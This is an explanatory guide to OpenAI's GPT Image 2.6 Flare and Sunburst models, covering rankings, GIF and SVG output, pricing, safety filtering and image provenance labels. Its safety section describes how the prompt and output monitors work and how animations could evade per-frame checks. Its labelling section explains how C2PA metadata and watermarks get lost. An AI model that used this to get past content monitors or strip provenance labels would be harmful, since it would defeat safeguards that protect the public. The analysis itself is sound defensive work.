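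Arena's scores use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Under the standard formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their direct comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 10-point lead therefore means winning about 51% of the time, which a customer would hardly notice. GPT Image 2's record 242-point lead over Nano Banana 2 in April implies a win rate of about 80%. The Next Web noted that OpenAI and Google had mostly been trading first place by small margins earlier in 2026.

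GPT Image 2 was still first in August, when Microsoft's new image model took second place. Microsoft's model is called MAI-Image-2.6, so a developer who looks for "Image 2.6" in a ranking may find the wrong company's product. 钟 (2026) reported in *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* that a preview version of it came first in Arena's separate ranking for text in images, with 1,374 points, ahead of an older Microsoft model with 1,284. For a poster full of labels, the shop should check the text ranking as well as the overall one, because the best model overall may not be the best at lettering.

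## Animated GIFs and scalable SVG files

The kettle shop may want a short animation of a rattling lid for its home page, and a logo that stays sharp on both a price tag and the side of a van. The developer sets `output_format` to `gif` for the animation and to `svg` for the logo, because an ordinary JPEG or PNG isn't suited to either.

### What a GIF stores

A GIF contains a series of still pictures, called frames, and how long to show each one. A frame can have at most 256 colors, so the smooth shine on an enamel kettle may turn into visible bands. Flat cartoon colors usually look better.

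In an animated GIF, the model has to repeat most of the picture exactly in every frame and change only what moves. Few people would notice a kettle handle that is slightly too long in a single picture, but if it is too long in only one frame, it twitches every time the animation repeats. The table under the kettle flickers if its wood grain differs from frame to frame.

People used to make the frames one at a time. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, describes asking ChatGPT for ten pictures in turn, saving them as numbered files, and uploading them in a zip file for ChatGPT to join. To smooth the loop, the post suggests "bouncing" the animation by copying earlier frames to the end, so it plays frames 0, 1, 2 and then 1 again. This would work for a rattling lid but not for steam, which would appear to flow back into the spout.

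One request to the 2.6 models returns the finished animation. OpenAI doesn't explain how the models keep the frames consistent. The models may draw all the frames as one large picture, which software then cuts up, but this is a guess. The default of 9 frames and the maximum of 16 would fit grids of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4.

### Starting from text, a sketch or a photo

The shop could send this request to the generations endpoint:

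```
{
  "model": "gpt-image-2.6-sunburst",
  "prompt": "A red kettle on a stove. The lid lifts, rattles and settles back in place. Keep the camera still. Make the motion loop smoothly.",
  "size": "512x512",
  "output_format": "gif",
  "frame_count": 9,
  "frame_duration_ms": 200
}
```

For a smooth loop, OpenAI advises developers to give the subject a starting pose to return to and to specify whether the camera moves. In its example, a monkey in a snowy forest lifts a paper lantern, looks up, blinks, and lowers the lantern.

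To animate an existing picture, such as a photo or a rough sketch, the developer sends it to the edits endpoint with the same GIF settings. ifanr's *GPT Images 2.6 突然发布，蓝色大肥鱼实现 GIF 表情包自由* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which an owl drawn by hand on lined paper became a moving character. A product photo would be a good starting point for the shop because it gives the model the real handle and label to copy.

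OpenAI doesn't support masks for GIFs, so the shop has to say in the prompt that only the lid may move.

### Length, size and looping

A GIF from the API can have 2 to 16 frames. According to OpenAI's image guide, each frame can stay on screen for 20 to 2,000 milliseconds. The default is nine frames of 200 milliseconds each, which makes a 1.8-second animation at five frames a second.

Films usually show 24 frames a second, so the default will look jerky by comparison. Sixteen frames of 40 milliseconds each would look much smoother, but the loop would last only 0.64 seconds. Sixteen frames of two seconds each would last 32 seconds and look like a slide show.

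OpenAI's API reference page, *Create image*, gives a different maximum delay, 655,350 milliseconds per frame, or almost eleven minutes. That is the limit of the GIF format, which stores each delay in hundredths of a second as a number up to 65,535. This is also why the API rounds delays to the nearest 10 milliseconds. Developers can avoid the conflict by keeping delays at or below 2,000 milliseconds.

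The `size` field gives the dimensions of each frame, which must still be multiples of 16. The monkey's frames measure 512x512, or 262,144 pixels, well below the minimum for a still picture, so that minimum evidently doesn't apply to individual frames.

The number of frames, their dimensions and the number of animations in a request all count toward a total pixel budget, but OpenAI does not give the size of this budget in its guide. If it is the same as the maximum for a still picture, 8,294,400 pixels, a sixteen-frame GIF could measure up to 720x720. When a request is over the limit, OpenAI advises reducing any of the three.

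OpenAI doesn't list a setting for how many times the animation repeats. But a GIF file can store a repeat count, so if the shop wants the lid to rattle three times and then stop, it can set the count afterward with other software.

OpenAI doesn't list GIF among the formats for transparent backgrounds either. A GIF pixel can only be fully transparent or fully solid, which tends to give cutouts jagged edges. The shop could instead ask for a plain background in the same color as its web page.

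Some developers may not be able to generate GIFs, because GIF output requires access to a preview for the selected model. OpenAI states this requirement in its API reference but omits it from the GIF instructions in its guide. Developers can check their access by sending a test request before building a feature around GIFs.

### Frame editing in ChatGPT

Oberoi (2026) reported in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for* that ChatGPT users can edit individual frames of a generated animation and set its playback speed from 0.5x to 2x. A 1.8-second loop would last 3.6 seconds at the slowest speed and 0.9 seconds at the fastest.

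OpenAI doesn't document an equivalent frame editor in the API, which returns the GIF as one finished file. Ordinary software can still easily change the speed by rewriting the delays, without redrawing anything. To repair a frame, the shop would have to extract it, send it to the edits endpoint as a still picture, and put the result back. The repaired frame could differ slightly from the frames around it, which would add a new flicker.

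### ifanr's GIF tests

ifanr, a Chinese technology site, tried the GIF feature and published its results the day after the release. Three of its tests are described in some detail:

| What ifanr asked for | What came back |
|---|---|
| A six-frame loop of a cartoon magic apprentice whose spell goes wrong and blackens his face, before he shakes off the soot and returns to his first pose | A fairly complete version of the sequence |
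| A cute animation made from a black and white line drawing of a bird | The bird blinked, hopped and gave off hearts. The model kept the drawing's line style and added only pink cheeks |
| A six-frame loop of an orange cat that kneads dough, sneezes, gets dough on its nose and licks it off | Most of the sequence, with a fairly consistent style and bakery background |

The apprentice and the cat are harder tests than the rattling lid because each must fit several actions into six frames. The bird tests whether the model can animate a drawing without changing its style. The bird took about 1 minute and 6 seconds, eleven times as long as the six seconds OpenAI advertises for Flare's fastest still picture. An app that offers GIFs should let customers do something else while they wait.

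ifanr's descriptions of these tests don't mention flicker or a jump at the end of the loop. But it described one result for each request, so the tests don't show how often such faults occur. It also didn't specify whether Flare or Sunburst made the animations.

ifanr concluded that Images 2.6 suits short loops with small movements, and that long videos, complex camera movements and more elaborate stories need a different kind of model. OpenAI's own examples fit that description. Two of them, made by the company OpenArt, show a cartoon office worker crying when share prices fall and celebrating when they rise, each in six frames with a fixed camera and background. Town, a startup that makes an AI office assistant, uses a small looping character to fill the wait for a reply.

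### Pixels and shapes

Suppose the shop's logo is a red circle with a white kettle inside, saved as a PNG of 100x100 pixels. The file records the color of each of those 10,000 pixels. Enlarging the logo to 1,000x1,000 requires a million pixels, so each original pixel has to fill a block of 100. Software can copy the original color across the whole block, which makes the circle's edge look like a staircase, or blend neighboring colors, which makes the edge blurry.

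An SVG stores instructions for drawing the logo. The red circle might take one line:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>
```

The first two numbers place the center of the circle 50 units from the left and 50 from the top, and the third sets the radius at 40. To show a 100-unit logo at 1,000 pixels, a web browser multiplies these numbers by ten and draws a new circle with a radius of 400 pixels, so the edge stays as sharp as before. The shop can also make the circle blue by changing one word in a text editor.

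Making an SVG is partly a writing task, because it involves choosing the shapes that make up the picture and describing them in text that a browser can read. One wrong number in that text can put a kettle's handle on the wrong side, a far more visible error than one wrong pixel in a PNG.

### How the API makes an SVG

To make an SVG file, the chosen image model, Flare or Sunburst, first draws an ordinary picture, which OpenAI calls a reference image. A second model, the SVG author, then uses that picture to write the file. OpenAI bills for the two models separately.

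OpenAI lists an `svg` field that lets developers with access to "SVG model selection" choose the second model. They name the author model in this field and can set how much reasoning effort it uses. Developers without this access have to leave the field out, and OpenAI doesn't specify which model writes their files.

The reasoning setting suggests that a language model writes the SVG much as it would write program code, whereas conventional tracing software follows the edges between colors in a finished picture. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the SVG generator uses the reference image, or whether it also receives the developer's prompt.

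The two-step process makes faults harder to fix. The quality and complexity settings apply only to the reference image, so raising them may not help if the image model drew a good handle and the second model copied it badly. The API reference lists no field that returns the reference image, so the shop can't easily tell which model made the mistake. It could send the same prompt with PNG output to see whether the image model tends to get the handle wrong, although this would generate a new picture instead of showing the original reference image.

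### Which pictures suit SVG

OpenAI recommends SVG for icons, illustrations and other graphics that need editable paths, shapes and colors. Logos suit SVG because they usually have a few flat colors and clear edges.

OpenAI's example is a logo for a bakery called Field & Flour. The prompt asks for clean shapes, a strong silhouette, few strokes and no gradients unless they are essential. A simple logo is easier to recognize at a small size and easier to describe as shapes. OpenAI also asks for a transparent background, which SVG output supports, so the bakery could put the logo on a paper bag or a colored sign without a white box around it.

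A photo of the kettle is a poor choice for an SVG because the light on its enamel changes gradually across thousands of shades. The file would need a huge number of shapes to look realistic, and with fewer it would look like a cartoon.

An SVG file can also contain a picture made of pixels, which would still blur when enlarged. The API's SVGs don't support embedded pictures, so the shop won't get a photo saved inside an SVG file. They don't support scripts either. A script inside an SVG can sometimes run in a visitor's browser, so SVGs without them are safer to put on a website.

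### Changing an SVG

The API can't turn the shop's old PNG logo into an SVG, because SVG output works only on the generations endpoint, which starts from a written prompt. The edits endpoint also can't accept an SVG as the image to edit. The shop would need tracing software to convert the old logo, or it could describe the logo in a prompt, though the new version may differ from the original.

A request can produce only one SVG, so a designer who wants to compare four logos has to send four requests. She may find it easier to compare PNGs first, but the API can't convert her favorite to SVG afterward. An SVG request with the same prompt would start from a new reference image.

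Once the shop has an SVG it likes, it can make small changes in a vector drawing program, whereas another request with a revised prompt might change the whole logo.

How easy this is depends on how the author model divided the picture. The shop can make the kettle blue by changing one color if its body is a single shape, but if the body is sixty fragments in slightly different reds, redrawing it may be quicker, even though the logo looks perfect on the screen. OpenAI provides the bakery logos from Flare and Sunburst as SVG files, so a designer can inspect the shapes before paying for a request.

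## What an image costs

Flare and Sunburst have the same token prices, and OpenAI hasn't changed them since the 2.5 models. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, gave these standard rates on November 21, 2026:

| Kind of token | Price per million | Cached price per million |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | $5 | $1.25 |
| Image input | $8 | $2 |
| Image output | $30 | None |

TrustList reported the same prices at launch. Text output has no price because the models return only images. OpenAI charges 10% more for processing in a chosen region with models released since March 5, 2026. That would apply to both 2.6 models if they support regional processing.

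### What a cached token is

A cached token is a piece of input that OpenAI's computers have recently processed and can reuse, so it costs a quarter of the usual price. For example, when a customer asks for a tenth change to a picture of a kettle, much of the conversation has already been processed for the ninth.

The kettle shop probably won't get this discount on the 2.6 models. For GPT Image 2 and the 2.5 models, OpenAI applies it only to the image tool in the Responses API, not to requests sent directly to the Image API. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the Responses API supports the 2.6 models, so the shop should budget for full price, even if it sends the same photo a hundred times.

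Developers who use a 2.5 model in the Responses API can't easily check the caching discount, because OpenAI includes it in the bill but leaves the number of cached image tokens out of the response. Developers also pay for the text model that handles the conversation, which could cost more than the caching saves.

### Working out a bill

To get the cost of a request in dollars, multiply the number of each kind of token by its price and add the results:

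cost = (5 × text input + 8 × image input + 30 × image output) / 1,000,000

Suppose the shop sends a photo of its kettle and asks for a yellow wall. The token counts below are assumptions, but the prices are OpenAI's:

| Kind of token | Count | Cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text input | 100 | $0.0005 | 1% |
| Image input | 1,000 | $0.0080 | 13% |
| Image output | 1,767 | $0.0530 | 86% |
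| Total | 2,867 | $0.0615 | 100% |

The finished picture accounts for most of the bill. Cutting the prompt in half would save a fortieth of a cent, so the shop shouldn't remove a sentence that protects the kettle's label.

Input adds more to the cost when a request includes several photos. OpenAI bills each input picture separately in GPT Image 2 edits, and the output's size and quality don't affect that charge, according to *gpt-image-2 edits* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Four reference photos of 1,000 tokens each would cost 3.2 cents, while GPT Image 2's cheapest square picture costs 0.6 cents. A developer making quick drafts from four photos could save more by leaving out one photo than by any change to the output.

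The post also says that OpenAI bills a request for several pictures as if each had been requested separately. If this is still true for 2.6, four versions of the yellow wall would cost about 25 cents, because the photo they share would be billed four times.

The figure of 1,000 tokens for a photo is a placeholder. In September, a forum user wrote in *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* that OpenAI hadn't documented how many tokens an input image uses in the 2.5 models. The shop can send one typical photo and read the count in the response's `usage` field.

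### Why the same price per token can give different bills

The number of output tokens depends on the model, the quality setting and the picture size. The clearest published example is GPT Image 2, the April model, for which OpenAI listed prices per picture. Dividing a price by $30 per million gives the approximate number of tokens:

| Quality | Square, 1024x1024 | Tokens in the square picture | Landscape, 1536x1024 |
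|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.006 | About 200 | $0.005 |
| Medium | $0.053 | About 1,770 | $0.041 |
| High | $0.211 | About 7,030 | $0.165 |

A high-quality square picture costs 35 times as much as a low-quality one. At high quality, the landscape picture costs 22% less than the square one, even though it has 50% more pixels. OpenAI says a larger picture can sometimes use fewer tokens if it isn't square, but doesn't explain why. A shop that crops its pictures might save money by comparing the prices of both shapes.

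These prices don't carry over directly to the newer models, because GPT Image 2 has three quality levels and the 2.5 models have five. The forum user found that the lowest and highest levels of 2.5 match GPT Image 2's lowest and highest levels in token use, so `max` is equivalent to the old `high`.

A test by a company that sells access to AI models supports this. Segmind's *GPT Image 2.5 API* calculated output token counts from its bills for five combinations of size and quality, and got 200, 443, 1,760, 1,376 and 3,340. It described this as a fourfold cut from GPT Image 2. One of those counts, 1,760, is about a quarter of what GPT Image 2 uses for a high-quality square picture and almost exactly what it uses at medium quality.

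A developer who moves from GPT Image 2 to a 2.5 model and keeps the setting at `high` may therefore pay about a quarter as much. But some of that saving could come from `high` now being a middle setting, so the developer should compare image quality as well as cost.

### Token counts for Flare and Sunburst

OpenAI's image guide has a calculator that estimates output tokens for the 2.6 models from the quality and size. One estimate is 823 tokens, or about 2.5 cents, which is between GPT Image 2's low and medium prices for a square picture. This isn't a standard price, but developers can enter their own settings to get an estimate for their images. They need to choose a specific quality and size, because OpenAI can't predict the cost of `auto` before it generates the picture.

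The calculator offers `xhigh` and `max` for the 2.6 models, so both settings evidently carried over from 2.5. It has a single entry for Sunburst and Flare, which suggests they use the same number of output tokens at the same quality and size. Segmind found the same for the 2.5 pair, which had identical costs in all five combinations it tested.

Flare therefore probably saves time but not money at the same settings. Sunburst could even be cheaper for some jobs. If Sunburst makes a good enough poster at medium quality and Flare needs high quality, the shop pays for fewer tokens by using Sunburst.

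Failed pictures also cost money. In its September prompting guide, OpenAI advised developers to measure the cost per accepted image and not to assume that the faster model costs less. In the earlier example, Flare gets a dense poster right 4 times in 10 and Sunburst 9 times in 10. If every attempt costs 5.3 cents, a usable poster costs about 13 cents with Flare and 6 cents with Sunburst.

### Drafting cheaply

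Drafting at low quality saves money. Suppose the shop's designer wants ten ideas for a sale banner. At GPT Image 2's prices for a square picture, ten low-quality drafts cost 6 cents and a high-quality version of the best one costs 21.1 cents, or about 27 cents in total. Making all ten at high quality costs $2.11, nearly eight times as much.

She also has to send the chosen draft back as a reference, which adds 0.8 cents if it uses 1,000 input tokens. Even so, she could make the final version nine times without spending more than $2.11.

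The saving may be smaller with newer models. If a high-quality picture uses 1,760 tokens, as it apparently does in 2.5, the drafts and the final version together cost about 11 cents, which is still only about a fifth of the 53 cents that ten high-quality pictures cost.

Low-quality drafts are good for choosing a composition or color scheme. They are less useful for a poster full of small labels, because blurry letters in a draft don't show whether the final version will be readable. At GPT Image 2's prices, drafting ten such posters at medium quality and finishing one at high would cost about 74 cents, roughly a third of the price of making all ten at high.

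### Complexity, markup, SVGs and GIFs

OpenAI doesn't charge a separate fee for the complexity setting. TrustList wrote that a picture's cost depends on its size and complexity, but OpenAI's calculator has inputs for quality and size, not complexity. This suggests that more planning doesn't add output tokens, although OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. The shop can check by sending the same request at low and high complexity and comparing the token counts.

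Edits with markup have the same token prices as other edits and no extra fee.

An SVG is harder to budget for because the shop pays two models' rates, one for the reference image and one for writing the file. Suppose the reference image costs 5.3 cents and the second model uses 5,000 output tokens. Writing the file would cost 5 cents with OpenAI's text model GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million output tokens. It would cost 20 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million, bringing the logo's total to about 25 cents. The second model's input would add to the bill, and OpenAI doesn't publish typical token counts for SVGs.

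OpenAI doesn't publish token counts for GIFs either. If it billed each frame as a separate 1024x1024 image from GPT Image 2, a nine-frame animation would cost about 5 cents at low quality and 48 cents at medium. But the frames can be much smaller, and OpenAI may count them together. A developer should make one short GIF and check the token count in its `usage` field before offering animations to customers.

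### Streamed previews

Each partial image that a developer streams as a preview costs an extra 100 output tokens, or 0.3 cents. OpenAI listed this charge in its 2.5 documentation and kept it in the November guide. Its cost estimate for the 2.6 models excludes previews, so they evidently cost extra with those models too.

The maximum of three previews adds 0.9 cents. That is 4% of the price of a high-quality square picture from GPT Image 2, but it would raise the price of a low-quality one from 0.6 to 1.5 cents. A low-quality picture should also arrive sooner, so the customer has less need for a preview.

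### The Batch discount

OpenAI's Batch service may be available for the 2.6 models, although OpenAI listed it as "not supported" at launch. By November 21, OpenAI had listed Batch prices for both models at half the standard rates: $2.50 per million tokens for text input, $4 for image input and $15 for image output. The same list included the 2.5 models, which had no Batch price when they came out.

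The lower image prices are almost certainly for Batch, where half price is the usual discount. When OpenAI opened Batch to GPT Image 1.5 and older models in the line, it offered 50% lower costs and separate, higher rate limits, according to an OpenAI email quoted in *Cheaper Batch API for GPT Images Support*, a post on the forum of the AI app builder Pickaxe. OpenAI also charges half price for some text models in Flex, another processing option, but it is winding Flex down and won't add new models.

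For 600 catalogue pictures at 5.3 cents each, the discount would cut the bill from $31.80 to $15.90. The separate rate limits could matter more to a new account that can make only a few pictures a minute. Because OpenAI's launch documentation contradicts the price list, the shop should submit a small batch first and check that OpenAI accepts it and charges the lower price.

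## Safety checks and the labelling of generated images

OpenAI's safety checks block some requests, so those requests return no image. OpenAI labels the images it returns so that people can find out that an AI model made them.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its safety reports, lists a system card (a developer's published safety report on a model) for Images 2.6. The card covers capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and image labels. The most detailed account we found of the checks is in the September card for Images 2.5. OpenAI built the 2.5 safeguards on those for Images 2.0 and probably kept the same foundation for 2.6, but the newer models' checks and test results may differ.

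### From the prompt to the finished picture

In the 2.5 card, OpenAI describes checks at three points:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it.
2. A separate safety model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, examines all the text and images that go into the image model. If any of it breaks the rules, no picture is made.
3. The monitor examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

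The monitor considers the prompt and the input images together because either can look harmless alone. For example, the prompt "Remove the clothes" is reasonable with a photo of a washing line but not with a photo of a coworker.

The finished picture needs a check because an image model can add things nobody asked for. A customer might ask the kettle shop's app for a bathroom full of steam and get a picture that includes a naked bather.

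The monitor also enforces a special policy against pictures that could help someone make a biological weapon. To test the 2.5 models on biology and hacking, OpenAI gave them questions from its tests for language models. Each model had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither Flare nor Sunburst reached the level OpenAI calls High in either subject. As a precaution, OpenAI still applies the biological safeguards for a High model.

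In later checks, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. According to its image guide, OpenAI may also require an organization to verify its identity before using the GPT Image models.

### Which checks apply in the API

OpenAI doesn't say that any of these checks apply only to ChatGPT, but it doesn't confirm that they all apply to the API either. The evidence is strongest for the check on finished pictures. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that this check blocked an API request to GPT Image 2.

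API developers have some control over how strict the checks are. *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, a listing on the AI platform Oxen.ai, gives two levels for that model's `moderation` field, `auto` and the less restrictive `low`. Developers may want to check that the 2.6 models accept the same values.

The `low` level doesn't turn the checks off. The developer in the forum post was already using `low` when OpenAI blocked the request, and complained that ChatGPT always allowed the same kind of picture. One person's experience doesn't prove that the API's filter is stricter. In ChatGPT, a language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, so the image prompts could have been different in the two products.

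### What a developer sees when a request is blocked

The blocked request in the forum post returned this information:

| Part of the error | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Status code | HTTP 400, "Bad Request" |
| Message | The safety system rejected the request, and the developer can contact OpenAI if this seems wrong |
| Stage | `output`, meaning the check on the finished picture |
| Category | `sexual` |

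The stage is the most useful detail for fixing the problem. A block at the output stage suggests that the prompt passed the checks but the picture didn't, so a more specific prompt may help. If the shop asked for a kettle in a Finnish sauna, for example, it could add that everyone is wearing a bathrobe. After a block at the input stage, the shop would have to change the prompt or replace a photo.

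The category is too broad to show exactly what triggered the block. In the sauna picture, `sexual` could refer to a bare shoulder or to something in the background, and the shop can't check which because the API doesn't return the blocked picture.

The developer had asked for six pictures and received none. In other cases, according to the post, the API returns fewer pictures than requested, with no error to explain the missing ones. Software should therefore count the pictures it receives before trying to display them.

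These details are from GPT Image 2, so an app for the 2.6 models should be able to handle a safety error even if the stage or category is missing.

### How the 2.5 models did in safety tests

OpenAI tested both 2.5 models with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The results add up to about 100% for each model:

| Result | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made a safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
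| The checks blocked the request or picture | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| An unsafe picture got through | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 11 would produce an unsafe image with Sunburst and 14 with Flare. Ordinary customers would see far fewer, because most aren't trying to break the rules.

Most of the prompts led to a safe picture. For example, a model asked for a gory battle might draw the battle without the gore. The exception was sexual prompts, of which OpenAI blocked 89.1% with Sunburst and 84.5% with Flare.

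OpenAI compared each model only with Images 2.0, so the results don't show that Sunburst is safer than Flare. Neither model had a statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 in the share of unsafe pictures that got through, but both made significantly more safe pictures, with fewer blocks.

The numbers for single categories are even less certain. OpenAI doesn't publish how many prompts each category had, but the percentages allow an estimate. Those for the sexual category are consistent with 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture getting through from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. The extremism percentages suggest only 39 prompts, with no unsafe pictures from Sunburst or Flare. Even if 5% of extremism prompts led to an unsafe picture, a test of 39 would produce none about 14% of the time.

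The weakest category was violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where Sunburst produced an unsafe picture for 2.86% of prompts and Flare for 3.27%. Images 2.0 did slightly better, at 2.45%. All three percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, which would mean seven unsafe pictures from Sunburst, eight from Flare and six from Images 2.0.

OpenAI used automated labels to decide which images were unsafe, and it warns that some of those labels may be wrong. It did not report how often the checks block harmless requests.

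### Why animation needs its own checks

Tests of the 2.5 models can't show how well OpenAI checks GIFs, because those models didn't make GIFs. A GIF can break the rules even if every frame is acceptable. Sixteen frames could each show one harmless word and together spell out a threat. A cartoon man is harmless with his arm at his side or half raised, but the full movement could be a Nazi salute.

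Runway, which makes AI video models, has described the same problem. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains that a frame may seem fine alone but be a problem in the context of the full video. Runway's new system for live video checks frames as the model produces them and stops the stream if it finds something harmful. It then checks the whole video before anyone can download or share it.

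A GIF can also hide a single bad frame. A viewer could easily miss a 20-millisecond frame at normal speed but find it by pausing the animation. A filter that checked only every fourth frame might miss it too. A GIF has at most 16 frames, so checking all of them is practical, but the filter also needs to assess them as a sequence.

The prompt helps somewhat, since a customer who wants a forbidden movement usually has to describe it. But the customer could describe it indirectly or upload a sketch that shows part of it.

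McDowell notes that streaming previews lets users see material before the final safety check. In the 2.5 card, OpenAI says that the monitor checks the final picture but doesn't mention the previews. The developer of a children's app may prefer to leave them off.

### What a recall of 77.7% means

Recall is the share of truly violating items that a filter catches:

recall = violating items caught / all violating items

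In its April card for Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the combined recall of two layers, one that checks prompts and one that checks pictures. An automated grader first used the consensus of ten judgments to decide which pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of those pictures at least one layer had caught.

Suppose the picture layer catches 70 of 100 violating pictures and the prompt layer catches 40. If 30 pictures are caught by both, the prompt layer adds only 10, and the combined recall is 80%.

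The reported overall recall for GIFs in Images 2.6 is 77.7%. If the figure is right, the filter missed about 22% of the violating GIFs in the test. We couldn't confirm the figure, and we found no description of how the test was designed, which categories it included, or whether it covered both Flare and Sunburst.

The filter misses 22.3% of the GIFs that break the rules, not of all GIFs, and most people request harmless ones. If people requested a million GIFs and one in a thousand broke the rules, the filter would miss 223, or about 0.02% of the total. If one in a hundred broke the rules, it would miss 2,230, or about 0.2%.

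Recall also doesn't show how many harmless GIFs the filter blocks by mistake. A filter that blocked everything would have 100% recall but be useless. We found no false-alarm rate for the GIF filter, but even a low one could matter. In the example with 1,000 violating GIFs in a million, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would block 9,990 harmless GIFs along with the 777 violating ones, so about 93% of the blocked GIFs would be harmless.

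In the 2.5 tests of still pictures, OpenAI blocked about 95% of the Sunburst cases that didn't end in a safe picture, and about 93% of the Flare cases. Both figures are higher than the 77.7% in the GIF test, but they aren't directly comparable with it. They don't quite measure recall, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, and the prompts may have been easier or harder than those in the GIF test. The gap is consistent with animations being harder to check, but it doesn't prove that they are.

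### How C2PA metadata identifies a picture

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording where a file came from. C2PA metadata is a small record attached to the file. It can include what software produced a picture, when, and whether the software created the picture or edited an existing one.

The record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the kettle from red to blue, the code no longer matches the file. The company that made the picture signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature to find out whether someone has altered the record.

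A valid record is strong evidence of where a file came from, but it doesn't show whether the picture is accurate. A picture of a real kettle in front of an AI-made yellow wall can have a valid record, and so can a picture of an invented kettle.

### How SynthID identifies a picture

SynthID puts the label in the picture itself. It changes the colors of the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a trained detector can recognize.

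In the 2.5 card, OpenAI says it uses the SynthID watermark in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. It describes SynthID as a second layer that makes labeling more resilient, and says no single method is enough. In its launch announcement for 2.5, OpenAI says it continues to use both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarking.

C2PA metadata can hold a detailed history of a picture but is easy to separate from it. The SynthID watermark is harder to separate, but people need a detector to read it. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the watermark identifies the particular model or only shows that AI made the picture.

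### Screenshots, re-saving and conversion

What happens to each label depends mainly on where it is stored:

| What someone does | C2PA metadata | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Decodes the API's response and saves the file unchanged | Stays | Stays |
| Takes a screenshot | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | May survive, because the screenshot copies the pixels |
| Re-saves the picture or converts it from PNG to JPEG | Usually lost, unless the software supports C2PA | May survive, although compression changes the pixels |
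| Crops or shrinks the picture heavily | Usually lost | Less likely to survive, because fewer pixels remain |

OpenAI doesn't publish survival rates for either label in the 2.5 card, so the table can't say how often the watermark survives.

The kettle shop could remove the metadata by accident. If it generates a 1920x1088 picture and trims eight rows of pixels with ordinary software, the new file probably won't have a C2PA record. A shop that wants to keep the record can use software that supports C2PA, or at least save the original file.

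Compositing could also weaken the watermark. If the shop pastes a small piece of AI-made wall over an electrical socket in a real photo, only that piece comes from the watermarked image, and a detector might not find enough of the watermark to recognize it.

A missing label therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Someone may have removed it, or used a model that never added one.

### Labels on GIF and SVG files

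OpenAI described its labels in the 2.5 card before its API could make GIFs and SVGs, so the card doesn't show whether either label applies to those formats.

The C2PA standard allows records in both GIF and SVG files, so OpenAI could attach one. A developer can check whether it does by opening a new file from the API in software that reads C2PA records. In an SVG, the record would be part of the file's text, so anyone could delete it with a text editor.

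SynthID could work in a GIF because its frames are made of pixels. But converting a picture to a GIF's 256 colors changes many of the small color differences that a watermark relies on. How well a detector can find the watermark might depend on whether OpenAI adds it before or after that conversion.

An SVG has no pixels to watermark. Even if the reference image has a SynthID watermark, the second model writes a new set of shapes, so the watermark's tiny color changes almost certainly won't carry over. If the shop then saves its SVG logo as a PNG, that file wouldn't have OpenAI's watermark either.

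## Products that adopted the models first

People can use Flare and Sunburst without an OpenAI account, because other companies offer the models inside their own products. Each company decides whether its users can choose between the two models and which of the new 2.6 features they get.

### Linearity

Linearity makes two design apps, Curve for drawing and Move for animation. It reportedly added both models on November 14, 2026, ten days after their release, but we couldn't confirm this. *News and updates!*, Linearity's list of new features, didn't mention either model on November 11, three days before the reported date. We also found no confirmed information on what each model does in the app or what users pay for it.

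The apps' existing features suggest where an image model would be useful. Curve, formerly Vectornator, is a vector drawing program, so its users build pictures from shapes and can later move or recolor each one. In October 2026, the company launched Linearity AI, which turns a single prompt into a design that users can resize, translate and adjust element by element on the web, a Mac or an iPad.

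A PNG from Flare would be harder to edit in such a program because it consists of pixels. The kettle shop's designer could place the picture in a layout, but she couldn't select the handle and bend it. Curve's Auto Trace feature converts pixels into shapes, and since 2024 it has had separate presets for sketches, photos, illustrations and basic shapes. The shop could use Auto Trace to convert its old PNG logo into shapes, which OpenAI's API can't do.

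Linearity may have little use for OpenAI's SVG output, even though an SVG from the API already consists of shapes and wouldn't need tracing. In September, Linearity added Arrow 2 and Arrow 2 Telos, two QuiverAI models that generate vector pictures with editable shapes. It could leave logos to those models and use Flare and Sunburst for pictures that look like photos, though this is a guess.

The rattling lid can also be animated in Move, which has accepted SVG files and exported GIFs since spring 2024. If the lid is a separate shape in the SVG, the designer can animate only that shape, so the handle and table can't change by accident between frames. This takes more work than a single request to Sunburst.

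Linearity introduced its subscription plans in February 2024, with a free Starter plan, a Pro plan for regular users and an Org plan for organizations. It may have changed them since, and we don't know which plans would include OpenAI's models.

### Netlify's AI Gateway

Netlify, a web hosting company, offered both models on November 4, the day OpenAI released them. It announced them in a short notice for developers, *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst and Flare now available in AI Gateway*.

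An AI gateway is a service that passes requests from a developer's program to the companies that run AI models. Without one, the kettle shop needs its own secret key from OpenAI and has to keep it out of the code that visitors' browsers download, because anyone who copied the key could make pictures at the shop's expense.

With a gateway, a request works like this:

1. A customer clicks a button on the shop's website.
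2. A small program on Netlify's computers, called a function, writes the request.
3. The gateway adds the credentials and forwards the request to OpenAI.
4. The picture comes back to the function, which sends it to the customer's browser.

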